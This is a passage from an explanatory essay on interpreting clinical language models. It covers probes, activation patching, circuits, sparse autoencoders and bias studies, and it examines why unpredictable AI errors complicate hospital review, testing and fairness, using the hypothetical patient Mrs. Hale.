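Here w · h is a weighted sum of the activations, and training determines the weights w and the constant b. If the probe is accurate on cases outside its training data, the activations contain information about contact with the vein. This is only a correlation, so the model's recommendation may not depend on that information.

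*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 short patient cases, 144 of which needed urgent action. The model caught 65 of the 144, or 45%. Yet a probe on its activations scored a random urgent case higher than a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. The researchers describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its behaviour.

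The size of that gap means little because one figure is the share of urgent cases caught and the other measures ranking. The probe also had an advantage, since the researchers trained it on the correct labels, while the model had only a prompt.

The mix of cases may have made urgency easier for the probe to detect. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those were urgent. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, and only 12 of those were urgent. If an urgent case were paired with a non-urgent one, ranking them by source alone would put the urgent case first about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. The probe may have learned partly to recognise the style of writing, much as the pneumonia network could use the source of an X-ray. It already reached 95.4% at layer 3, near the start of the network, which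 suggests that fairly superficial clues were enough.

### Copying activations from one run to another

To test whether activations affect an answer, a researcher has to change them. In activation patching, the researcher copies some activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes.

Suppose a model recommends surgery when Mrs. Hale's doctor describes her in full sentences and chemotherapy when the doctor writes in note form. Both prompts end with the same question. Let d be the model's score for "surgery" minus its score for "chemotherapy". If d is +2 for the full sentences and −1 for the notes, then at temperature 1 the chance that the model recommends surgery is 88% with the full sentences and 27% with the notes.

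The researcher runs the full-sentence version and saves the numbers that layer 20 adds at the last token. The researcher then runs the note version, replaces layer 20's numbers at the last token with the saved ones, and lets the model finish. If d rises from −1 to +1.4, the copied numbers restore

(1.4 − (−1)) / (2 − (−1)) = 2.4 / 3 = 80%

of the gap. The advice flips back to surgery. Nothing else differed between the two runs on the notes, so the copied numbers caused the flip.

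The result does not show what those numbers represent. They might encode a mistaken reading of the scan, or a guess that notes come from a busy specialist with harder cases. The result also depends on how much the researcher copies. Replacing the network's entire state at that depth would restore 100% of any gap, because every later step depends only on that state, so patching is informative when a small piece restores a large share.

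The shares restored by different layers don't have to add up to 100%. Layer 12 might restore 60% on its own, perhaps because it supplies layer 20 with the same information. Copying in the opposite direction can also give a different result. If the researcher puts layer 20's numbers from the notes into the full-sentence run and d falls only from +2 to +1.5, the gap closes by 17%. In that case, layer 20 can switch the advice to surgery, but other parts of the network can keep the advice at surgery without it.

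A simpler method, zero-ablation, sets part of the network to zero instead of copying numbers from another run. It needs no second prompt, but it can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Neither method can explain why two runs on the same prompt conflict when they differ only by a random draw, and feature attribution can't either.

### Short and long answers to the same question

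By patching or ablating many components in turn, researchers can assemble a circuit, a subset of the network that they claim carries out a task. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, used circuits to study inconsistent answers. They took 600 Wikipedia articles, half popular and half obscure, had an LLM write five factual questions about each, and checked the questions by hand. Sixteen open models, with between 1 and 12 billion learned values, answered each question alone and as part of a longer request that combined all five, using deterministic decoding throughout.

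Most models got between 30% and 50% of the questions right in each format, and nearly all did better when the question stood alone. Almost every model got the same grade in both formats on 73% to 78% of the questions, but more often because both answers were wrong than because both were right.

In the longer answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. A doctor who asks about surgery, drug doses, diet and follow-up in one message might therefore get better answers by asking about each separately, though the later questions in the study may also have been harder. The researchers also report momentum, meaning that a model that had just got four facts right got the next one right 57% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. A simpler explanation is that some topics are easier than others. A model that gets four facts right about a famous person has probably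 learned a lot about that person, so it would probably get the fifth right even if the earlier answers had no effect on it.

The researchers analyzed the internals of four small Qwen models. For each model, they chose 30 questions it had answered correctly in both formats and 30 it had answered correctly in only one. For every token of an answer, they set the model's components to zero one at a time and measured how far the token's score fell. The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and blocks that process each token separately. The researchers then built a circuit for each token, starting with the most important component and adding more until the circuit recovered at least 90% of the original score. A matching procedure combined the comparisons between tokens' circuits into one similarity score for each pair of answers.

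| Measure of similarity | Right in both formats | Right in only one |
|---|---|---|
| Components shared, out of all those in either circuit | 0.316 | 0.272 |
| Components shared, out of the smaller circuit | 0.552 | 0.499 |

Four other measures, which compared how important each component was in the two answers, showed the same pattern. Using all six measures, a simple classifier could tell consistent pairs from inconsistent ones with 76% accuracy (78% according to the paper's summary), where guessing would give 50%. A classifier using only one of them, the agreement between the rankings of attention heads, did about as well.

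Consistent answers tend to come from only slightly more similar circuits than inconsistent ones. Even when a model gave the right answer both times, the two circuits shared less than a third of their components. A model can evidently produce the same fact through quite different circuits, so a doctor could not treat a difference between circuits as a sign of a mistake.

It is also unclear whether using different components causes the inconsistency or results from it. In an inconsistent pair, one answer is wrong and so usually contains different words, and producing different words may require different components even if the model retrieved the fact in the same way. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues acknowledge that copying activations between matched prompts could have given more precise results than setting them to zero, but such prompts are hard to construct for long answers. Their classifier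 is of little use as a warning because it needs both answers, and a user who has both can already see whether they conflict.

### One task, several circuits

Researchers usually look for a circuit by collecting examples of a task, scoring the network's internal connections on each example and averaging the scores. This method always returns one circuit, even if the model handles different examples in different ways. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested the assumption that a model handles all the examples in the same way, using GPT-2 Small, from 2019, and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

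The four tasks were much simpler than medical advice. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In another, it is given a description of which object is in each box and names the object in one of them. The other two were addition and continuing a repeated sequence.

The researchers measured how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour with

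faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the lead of the right answer's score over an alternative answer's score. G is the full model, C is the circuit alone and ∅ is the model with the circuit's components disabled. This is the same calculation that gave 80% for Mrs. Hale's two phrasings. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the disabled one.

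They first mixed two tasks on purpose, addition and the boxes. In Llama, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for the boxes had 0.60 on the boxes but only 0.12 on addition, so the model apparently handles the two tasks differently. Yet an even mixture of both tasks produced a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Almost all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

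They then made 32 variants of the four tasks by changing the complexity, the grammar or the subject matter. One variant had three people instead of two, and another used the passive voice. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted the transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than that other variant's own circuit by more than chance could explain.

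| Task | Both circuits transferred | Only one transferred | Neither transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in the box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in only 32% of the pairs, so the researchers concluded that a circuit carries over in fewer than half of them. But each pair allows two transfers, and 172 of the 272 (63%) succeeded. The box task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. In the sequence task, every circuit transferred.

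Some of the failures were large. A Qwen circuit for naming the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but 0.27 when the prompt asked for the eighth object, a change to the prompt that a user would hardly notice.

One-way transfer may mean that one circuit includes the other. In Llama, for instance, a circuit for sums of three numbers also covered sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two did not cover sums of three. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. Even in those pairs, a circuit is not the only possible description of what the model does. Rai and colleagues cite 2026 research by Xi Chen and others, who found that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task.

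Overlap between circuits is also a poor guide to whether they will transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits in a pair transferred, 0.55 when one did and 0.45 when neither did. This weakens the case made by the study of short and long answers, because much of its evidence consists of small differences in overlap.

We therefore can't safely assume that one task has one mechanism, even when the task is finding an object in a box. Recommending treatment for pancreatic cancer covers far more varied cases. A researcher who averaged over 600 such patients might find a faithful circuit and still miss a mechanism that affects only a few of them, possibly the ones for whom the advice is wrong.

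As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group the examples by which connections matter for each one, then look for a circuit in each group. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, this method largely separated the two variants without using labels, although the researchers set the number of groups. The resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two under random grouping. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

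### Features and attribution graphs

A circuit consists of parts of the network, and knowing that attention head 10 in layer 6 matters tells a doctor nothing about medicine. A single activation is hardly easier to interpret, since the same one may be high for pancreatic tumours, kidney disease and legal contracts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations in terms of a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form:

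f = σ(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where x is the list of activations, f the strengths of the features and x̂ the reconstruction. The function σ typically turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the tables W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most features inactive, for example by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

with λ setting how heavily active features count against the result.

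Suppose a tiny network has two activations, and the autoencoder has three features. Contact with a vein points in the direction (1, 0), diabetes in the direction (0, 1) and heart failure in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (3, 4) could mean vein contact at strength 3 and diabetes at strength 4, or heart failure alone at strength 5. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours heart failure. That description is wrong if Mrs. Hale's tumour touches a vein and she has diabetes.

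Someone then has to name the features, usually by having an LLM describe the texts that activate each one most strongly. These names can be misleading in a new field. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found that a feature publicly labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" often responded to heart-valve replacements in hospital notes. They had to relabel the features using clinical text.

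Medical researchers have also applied the method to systems other than chatbots. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) kept only ten features from a medical-imaging network and still recovered up to 87.8% of its performance on later tasks. *Glyph* (2026) combines features from scans, written reports and laboratory results, and warns that standard autoencoders tend to split broad concepts into many narrow ones. "Contact with a vein" might then become several features, and if researchers switched one off, the others could still influence the advice.

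The features may also depend more on the tool than on the network. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained autoencoders on a small model of patients' health records, changing only the random numbers at the start. Only 21% of the features reappeared, so the researchers treat individual features as illustrations, not as stable parts of the model. A hospital that found a feature behind one wrong recommendation would need to retrain the autoencoder and check that the feature reappears.

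An attribution graph links features into a chain from the prompt to one output token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build the graph by replacing parts of the original model with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate them. They then trace which features in the substitute raise or lower the activation of others. The graph describes the substitute rather than the original model, so researchers have to test its predictions by changing the original.

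In a companion paper, Anthropic researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that is now outdated. They described to the model a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude answered "visual disturbances", a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

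The word "pre-eclampsia" did not appear in the prompt, but features for it were active. Features for pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by those for blood pressure and then the other symptoms. The pre-eclampsia features in turn activated features for visual problems and protein in the urine, the model's two most likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease were also active. Suppressing the pre-eclampsia features changed the most likely answer to decreased appetite, which fits those diseases instead.

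The suppression test provides causal evidence that the model reached its answer through an unstated diagnosis, as a doctor might. However, this was a textbook case with one obvious diagnosis, and the researchers present it only as a proof of concept. The graph was less clear for a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles. Claude suggested asking him about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing two heart conditions. Mrs. Hale's case, which has two defensible treatments, is probably closer to this second example.

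### Gender and race in clinical models

Researchers have used these tools to find out how a patient's gender or race affects a model's medical output. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studied the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct. When asked to describe patients with multiple sclerosis, the model described a woman 94% of the time, though women make up about 76% of real patients in the United States.

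The researchers saved the activations for the word "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied them to the last part of the disease's name. Copying them at layer 18, in the middle of the network, had the greatest effect. The unchanged activations did little, but doubling them made every invented patient male. Race was harder to change, and the researchers had more success when they copied activations at several neighbouring layers together. This suggests that the model stores race less compactly than gender.

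They then looked at a question closer to medical advice, using the hospital summaries of 1,000 women with anxiety. They replaced the gendered words and used patching to assign a gender or a race. The model classified patients as at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when the assigned gender was female rather than male, and 8.25 points more often when the assigned race was Black rather than white. The results varied considerably across four wordings of the question, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 5.8 points.

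Writing the gender or race in the prompt produced differences of 3.6 and 4.3 points, respectively. Patching therefore had almost twice as large an effect for race as writing it in the prompt, perhaps because the researchers had doubled the activations. A difference is not necessarily an error, since doctors in the United States diagnose depression more often in women. The researchers did not measure the correct rate for these patients, so the experiment shows that gender and race affect the answer but not how large the effect should be.

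Ahsan and Wallace used sparse autoencoders on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 to find the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black. Only 4.3% of the hospital notes they used mentioned race. In both models, the best feature responded to "African American", as expected, but also to cocaine use, imprisonment and gunshot wounds.

When the researchers strengthened this feature and asked whether a patient was likely to become belligerent, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening the features for white patients changed that share by −1 point in the smaller model and +9 in the larger one. None of the models' written reasons mentioned race, although the prompt made the models state the patient's race before answering.

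These increases probably overstate the influence of race. The feature responds to violence as well as to race, so strengthening it may have introduced the concept of violence directly. The researchers also picked the strength that produced the most "yes" answers without spoiling the text. The experiment shows that the link exists inside the models, but not how much it matters when a doctor submits an ordinary note.

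The link was hard to find on more realistic tasks. The team asked the models to look for evidence of a diagnosis in a patient's notes, or to decide whether a patient in pain should get medication, and compared the results for Black and white patients. The models treated the two groups differently on every task. Yet switching off all the features related to race changed the score difference between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%, and in three of five tests it had no effect on the racial gap. Adding a sentence telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests.

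Examining the features revealed a troubling association, but the simpler remedy worked better. The researchers suggest that in complex cases, race may be spread across many features and mixed with medical concepts. If so, a developer could not remove its influence without damaging information the model needs.

### From finding a cause to correcting an error

Basu and colleagues tried to use what they found inside the models to make them catch more of the urgent cases. Besides Qwen, they tested Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down.

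| Change to the model | Missed urgent cases corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress concepts linked to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: set 20 hazard features to their level in detected cases | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift the activations at layer 22 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: strong shift at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

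Changing random concepts in Steerling corrected more errors than changing the relevant ones, though both introduced more errors than they corrected. The corrections are therefore not evidence that the researchers had found the cause of the errors. The two shifts in Qwen moved the activations in missed cases towards those typical of detected cases. Only the strong shift gave a clear net gain, and it left 60 of the 79 missed cases uncorrected.

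The autoencoder's failure is less informative. Basu and colleagues trained it on text from only 400 cases, and it left an average of 1,455 features active per token, far too many to call sparse. Changing random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak. A better autoencoder might do more. But the probe's score of 98.2% did not measure how difficult the repair would be, because information can be present in the activations without determining the answer.

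### Will the finding hold for the next patient?

The computation these methods require limits how many patients anyone can study. In the analysis by Rai and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B has about a million connections. Testing each with a separate run would take a million runs for one prompt, so researchers use faster gradient-based approximations, which can be wrong. An attribution graph explains one token, while a recommendation for Mrs. Hale may contain several hundred. A doctor who uses a commercial model through a website has no access to its activations, so only the developer could do this work.

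Attribution graphs also leave out important parts of the computation. They don't show how attention heads select which earlier tokens to take information from, or explain why a feature stayed inactive. If a model recommends a long operation despite Mrs. Hale's severe heart failure, the doctor would want to know why the heart failure had no effect, and an attribution graph is poorly suited to answering that.

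Some results do carry over to new cases. Ahsan and colleagues took the activations for "prostate" from a prompt about prostate cancer and copied them into unfinished sentences about nurses, secretaries and teachers. After tuning the strength on 20 sentences, they changed the model's next pronoun from female to male in 25 of the 26 others. But gender is a simple attribute with an obvious effect on the next word, while a choice between two cancer treatments depends on many clinical findings at once.

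For a treatment choice, a researcher would have to state in advance what the finding predicts. Suppose layer 20 restores 80% of the gap between the two phrasings of Mrs. Hale's case. The researcher could predict that it will restore at least half the gap for other patients whose advice changes with note form, then test 50 of them. If the prediction held for 45, the layer would be a good place for a developer to look for a general fault. If it held for only 12, the original result would apply to little beyond Mrs. Hale's case.

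Even if the test succeeded, the doctor could not use it to predict which patients' advice will change, because it starts from patients whose advice has already changed. To warn the doctor beforehand, researchers would have to recognise from a new case which mechanism the model will use. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new examples to their groups, and their examples involved apples, boxes and sums rather than medical cases.

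## Why does it matter in healthcare if no pattern can be found?

If nobody can tell in advance which patients will get wrong advice, a hospital has to check all the advice or accept that it will miss most of the errors. Its doctors can't learn when to overrule the system, and tests on past patients are a weaker guide to the advice future patients will get. A patient who is harmed may never learn why. Even so, a system with unpredictable errors can be better than the alternatives, and scattered errors can be fairer than errors that always affect the same people.

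### The cost of checking

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 treatment recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and specialists have time to review 100. If all the errors fall in a recognisable group of 100 patients, such as those with kidney disease, the specialists can review that group. If the errors are scattered, the specialists can only pick 100 cases at random.

| | Errors in one known group | Scattered errors |
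|---|---|---|
| Errors found in 100 reviews | 50 | 5 on average |
| Reviews per error found | 2 | 20 |
| Errors left in the other 900 recommendations | 0 | 45 on average |

If the errors are scattered, 5% of the recommendations that nobody reviewed are still wrong. To find 45 of the 50 errors, the specialists would have to review about 900 cases. At ten minutes each, that takes 150 hours, compared with 17 hours for the kidney patients.

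These figures assume that specialists recognise every error they see. If they recognise 80%, they will find 40 errors in the known group and four in the random sample. The gap could be wider in practice, because a reviewer who has just approved 19 sound recommendations may not check the twentieth carefully.

Even an imperfect pattern can help reviewers find errors. If there are 50 errors among 1,000 patients, and 20 of them fall in one group of 100, reviewing that group finds four times as many errors as reviewing 100 patients at random. The earlier tests showed that a model's stated confidence is often a poor substitute for such a pattern.

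A pattern also helps a hospital learn from a mistake. One wrong recommendation from System B for a kidney patient can lead the hospital to stop using it for all kidney patients. After a mistake by System C, the hospital learns only to distrust the advice for that exact record, and it may never see a similar one.

### How simple must a pattern be?

Doctors can use a pattern only if they can learn it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how simple and how regular a system's errors must be for people to learn when to overrule it. Online workers watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line while an AI system called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. They could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button that gave the correct answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned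 nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

The researchers had decided at random which objects were defective, so workers couldn't tell by looking at them. Workers could do well only by working out when Marvin failed. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The worker made most of their mistakes in about the first 45 rounds, before realising that colour didn't matter.

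Workers earned less when the errors followed two rules, such as "red squares and small circles", than when they followed one. They also tended to earn less as the number of visible features increased.

Bansal and colleagues then made the errors less regular. In one version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, and in another on 70%. In both, it was never wrong on the other objects. The share of workers who made the better choice rose with practice, although the less regular errors made it harder for them to trust Marvin when it was right. In a third version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, and the share who made the better choice stayed close to 50%.

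That last version still had a strong pattern, but the workers failed to use it. The payments may be part of the reason. Even a worker who knew the rule would have earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent by accepting Marvin's judgement of an object the rule didn't cover, compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no errors on those objects. The extra errors therefore made the rule harder to notice and less worth learning. In a hospital, a few unexplained errors outside the known problem group could similarly make the remaining advice much less useful.

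Each version had only 25 workers. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless participants, but this may also have removed people who tried to learn the rule and failed. Doctors have an advantage over these workers because they might suspect early that kidney disease matters. But the workers saw the result of every choice at once, while Mrs. Hale's doctor may wait months and never learn what the other treatment would have done. A patient's record also has far more features than a coloured shape. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI error, so there is little other evidence.

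Doctors can sometimes learn about a pattern from a system's developer. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how a system performs on particular groups of cases. System B's developer would need only one sentence about kidney disease, but System C's developer could only state its average accuracy.

A pattern that doctors have learned can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues say their earlier work showed that a more accurate version of a system can make the people using it perform worse if it introduces errors where they have learned to trust it. Suppose an update halves System B's error rate to 10% but moves the errors from kidney patients to patients with diabetes. Doctors who still ignore its advice only for kidney patients will now accept wrong advice for up to ten patients in every hundred, where before they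 accepted none.

### Expectations borrowed from people

Doctors who know of no pattern in a system's inconsistency still have to decide when to use it, and they are likely to go by what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such judgements. They asked participants how likely an LLM was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered another, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these responses, using 79 sets of questions ranging from law to arithmetic.

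For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were fairly predictable. A small language model trained on the responses could distinguish a pair that changed people's estimates from one that didn't about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether these expectations suited eight LLMs. Let b be a person's estimate that the model will answer correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for one question is

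y b + α (1 − y)(1 − b)

so people score well by being confident about right answers and doubtful about wrong ones. A larger α gives more weight to the wrong answers. It corresponds to a cautious user who relies on the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α). The researchers averaged the scores over many questions and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1.

GPT-4 scored best (0.569) for a user who requires 50% confidence but worst (0.379) for one who requires 99%, behind the much smaller Alpaca (0.392). The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the gap is small, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with software making the estimates in place of people. The scores are better evidence of a problem that all eight models shared. At the 99% setting, a model's score is close to the average doubt about the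 questions it got wrong, so people would still have given its wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right.

A model can therefore become more capable and still give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues compare a model that can only do arithmetic with a better one that can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. People who see the first model's limits will use it only for arithmetic, which it always gets right. But if they see the second model solve an advanced problem, they may also trust it with basic ones. If they then use it equally for all three subjects, it will be wrong a third of the time.

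All eight models are now out of date, and participants saw only one answer before revising their estimates. A doctor with months of experience might judge better, but experience with one task can also mislead. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people carried expectations from their most recent task into the next one. A doctor who has just received good advice on a pancreatic tumour might therefore trust the system too much on a bile-duct tumour.

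*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux which found that people also tend to assume that whatever is hard for a person is hard for an AI system. This assumption was wrong for leading models in 2025. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere rewrote well-known puzzles to make them trivial. The models tended to solve the originals and fail on the easy versions, apparently because they had memorised the originals.

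More recent models also fail at some tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six of them on 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% right and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. No problem was solved by all six models, and the sets of problems they solved overlapped only weakly, so knowing where one model does well would help little in predicting where another will. Such gaps between people and models can close quickly, as happened with the puzzles on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly.

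The type of question may not be a reliable guide either. *BrainBench* (2026) put 100 common-sense questions to eight Claude and GPT models. Ten questions got a correct answer from every model on every run, and three never got one from any model. At least one category contained questions of both kinds. This is weak evidence, because each category had only five questions and the study did not test how people would do, but it is consistent with the concern that users can't tell safe questions from unsafe ones.

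Other results are more encouraging. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on program code that had been made confusing. The reasoning models tended to fail where people did, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, while the other models showed almost no such tendency. Even the highest correlation leaves nearly four-fifths of the variation unexplained. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that stronger reasoning models gave wrong answers on visual puzzles that were harder to tell apart from people's than weaker models' wrong answers were. But the main comparison covered only 56 puzzles on which people and every version of the models had made mistakes, so it doesn't show whether models and people tend to fail on the same puzzles.

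*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that as models reason more, they solve more of the problems that people find hard, so human difficulty becomes a worse guide to whether a model will fail. The length of a model's reasoning also increasingly reflected how hard people found the problem rather than how likely the model was to fail. A model may therefore write at length about Mrs. Hale simply because people find cases like hers hard, which makes long reasoning a less dependable warning for her doctor than the earlier experiments on variance might suggest.

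### What a clean test can rule out

A hospital might hope to avoid these problems by testing the system before using it. Suppose it tries 300 cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so the hospital can set an upper 95% bound of about 1% on the error rate. For n cases without an error, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000.

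The bound applies only to patients drawn from the same population as the test cases. If six of the 300 patients had bile-duct cancer, the upper bound for that disease alone is 39%. A hospital where half of the patients have bile-duct cancer couldn't use the 1% figure.

If the hospital suspects that the AI does badly on bile-duct cancer, it can test it on 300 patients with that cancer and get a bound of 1% for them too. Without a suspected pattern, the hospital doesn't know which groups to test. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has diabetes, divide patients into 1,024 groups. Testing 300 patients from each group would take more than 300,000 cases, and the errors might still depend on an eleventh fact.

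Repeating the same cases doesn't solve the problem. A tester who runs 60 cases five times each has 300 answers, but a system like System C gives the same answer each time a case is repeated. The result is therefore based on only 60 cases, and the upper bound is about 5%. If the provider replaces the model, the bound no longer applies.

Doctors' choices can also make the patients System C is used for different from those in the test. Vafa and colleagues point out that people choose what to ask a model according to where they think it will do well. If doctors send System C only the cases they find difficult, its error rate on those cases could be very different from its rate in the test.

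Completely random errors would cause less trouble here. If every patient had the same 5% chance of wrong advice, a change in the mix of patients wouldn't affect the error rate, and a hospital could predict it well from a random sample. But a hospital that has found no pattern can't conclude that none exists. If long scan reports are the hidden cause of System C's errors, the errors may look random until the radiology department adopts a longer template. The error rate could then rise sharply, even though the system and the patients haven't changed.

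### Unequal treatment and the lack of a reason

Suppose Mrs. Hale gets surgery on the system's advice, while a patient with a nearly identical scan gets chemotherapy and does better. Mrs. Hale might complain that doctors should treat similar cases the same way, and that nobody can tell her why they treated hers differently.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, question whether an arbitrary decision is wrong in itself, writing mainly about jobs and loans. They say "arbitrary" could mean unpredictable, not bound by rules, or unreasonable. They use a version of the last, in which a decision is arbitrary if the method behind it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. An employer who uses such a method may turn away good applicants, but Creel and Hellman argue that this doesn't wrong the applicants, because an employer doesn't owe it to them to pursue its own interests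 efficiently. It would be different if the employer had promised to use certain criteria or had rejected someone because of race.

Creel and Hellman apply the same reasoning to the principle of treating like cases alike. If the principle requires an organisation to apply its rule consistently, they expect algorithms to comply, because the same input gives the same result. LLMs, however, often give different results for the same input. Creel and Hellman might reply that an LLM which recommends surgery to 60% of patients like Mrs. Hale is following a consistent rule at a more general level, much like a lottery. If the principle instead requires the rule itself to give similar people similar results, a failure means only that the rule works less well than it could.

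Their argument doesn't carry over directly to medicine, because doctors do have a duty to act in their patients' interests. Creel and Hellman allow for such duties, but they would say the wrong is then failing the patient, not being arbitrary. This seems right if surgery was a bad choice for Mrs. Hale, because she would have the same complaint even if the other patient had never existed.

The case is harder when both treatments were defensible and a random draw decided between them. Medical trials also assign treatments at random when experts don't know which is better, but the patients agree to it beforehand. Mrs. Hale's strongest complaint is that nobody told her there was a choice. Her doctor could have addressed this by discussing both treatments with her, even without finding any pattern in the system's advice.

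Reasons also have practical uses. Creel and Hellman note that requiring an explanation can help expose improper motives such as racial bias, show people what they could change, and let them correct false information about themselves. If a system recommended against surgery because Mrs. Hale's record wrongly listed severe heart failure, telling her the reason would let her correct the record. With System C, the hospital could tell her only how accurate the system is overall.

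The lack of a pattern also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. A doctor who uses System B for a kidney patient has ignored a known warning. No such warning exists for System C, so when a doctor follows its advice, the question becomes whether the hospital should have bought the system or the developer should have sold it.

Creel and Hellman see a more serious wrong when many organisations use the same system, or different systems trained on similar data. An applicant rejected by one employer for no good reason can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same flawed software, it may shut them out of a whole field of work. Creel and Hellman object to this repeated exclusion even when the software is useful to the employers. It is worse when the decisions are arbitrary, because the employers then can't justify it even by their own interests.

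Creel and Hellman cite a review which found that deep-learning medical systems drew their patient data disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York. Hospitals elsewhere could buy different products that make the same mistakes. A second opinion would then give a patient little protection. If three hospitals all use System C, the 20% of patients it gets wrong will get the same wrong advice at all three. If the hospitals use three systems that are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three will be wrong for only 0.8% of patients.

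As a remedy, Creel and Hellman recommend keeping several models that perform about equally well and picking one at random for each decision. In their example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are well qualified. One model accepts all ten except Juan, and another accepts all ten except Alice. Choosing between the models at random gives both Juan and Alice a chance, with little or no loss to the employer.

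Picking a model at random works less well for treatment, because Mrs. Hale can't take back an operation the way Juan can apply for another job next week. It also doesn't change the average number of wrong recommendations. A hospital with several good models would do better to run all of them on her case and send it to a specialist if their recommendations differ.

### The case for accurate but unexplained systems

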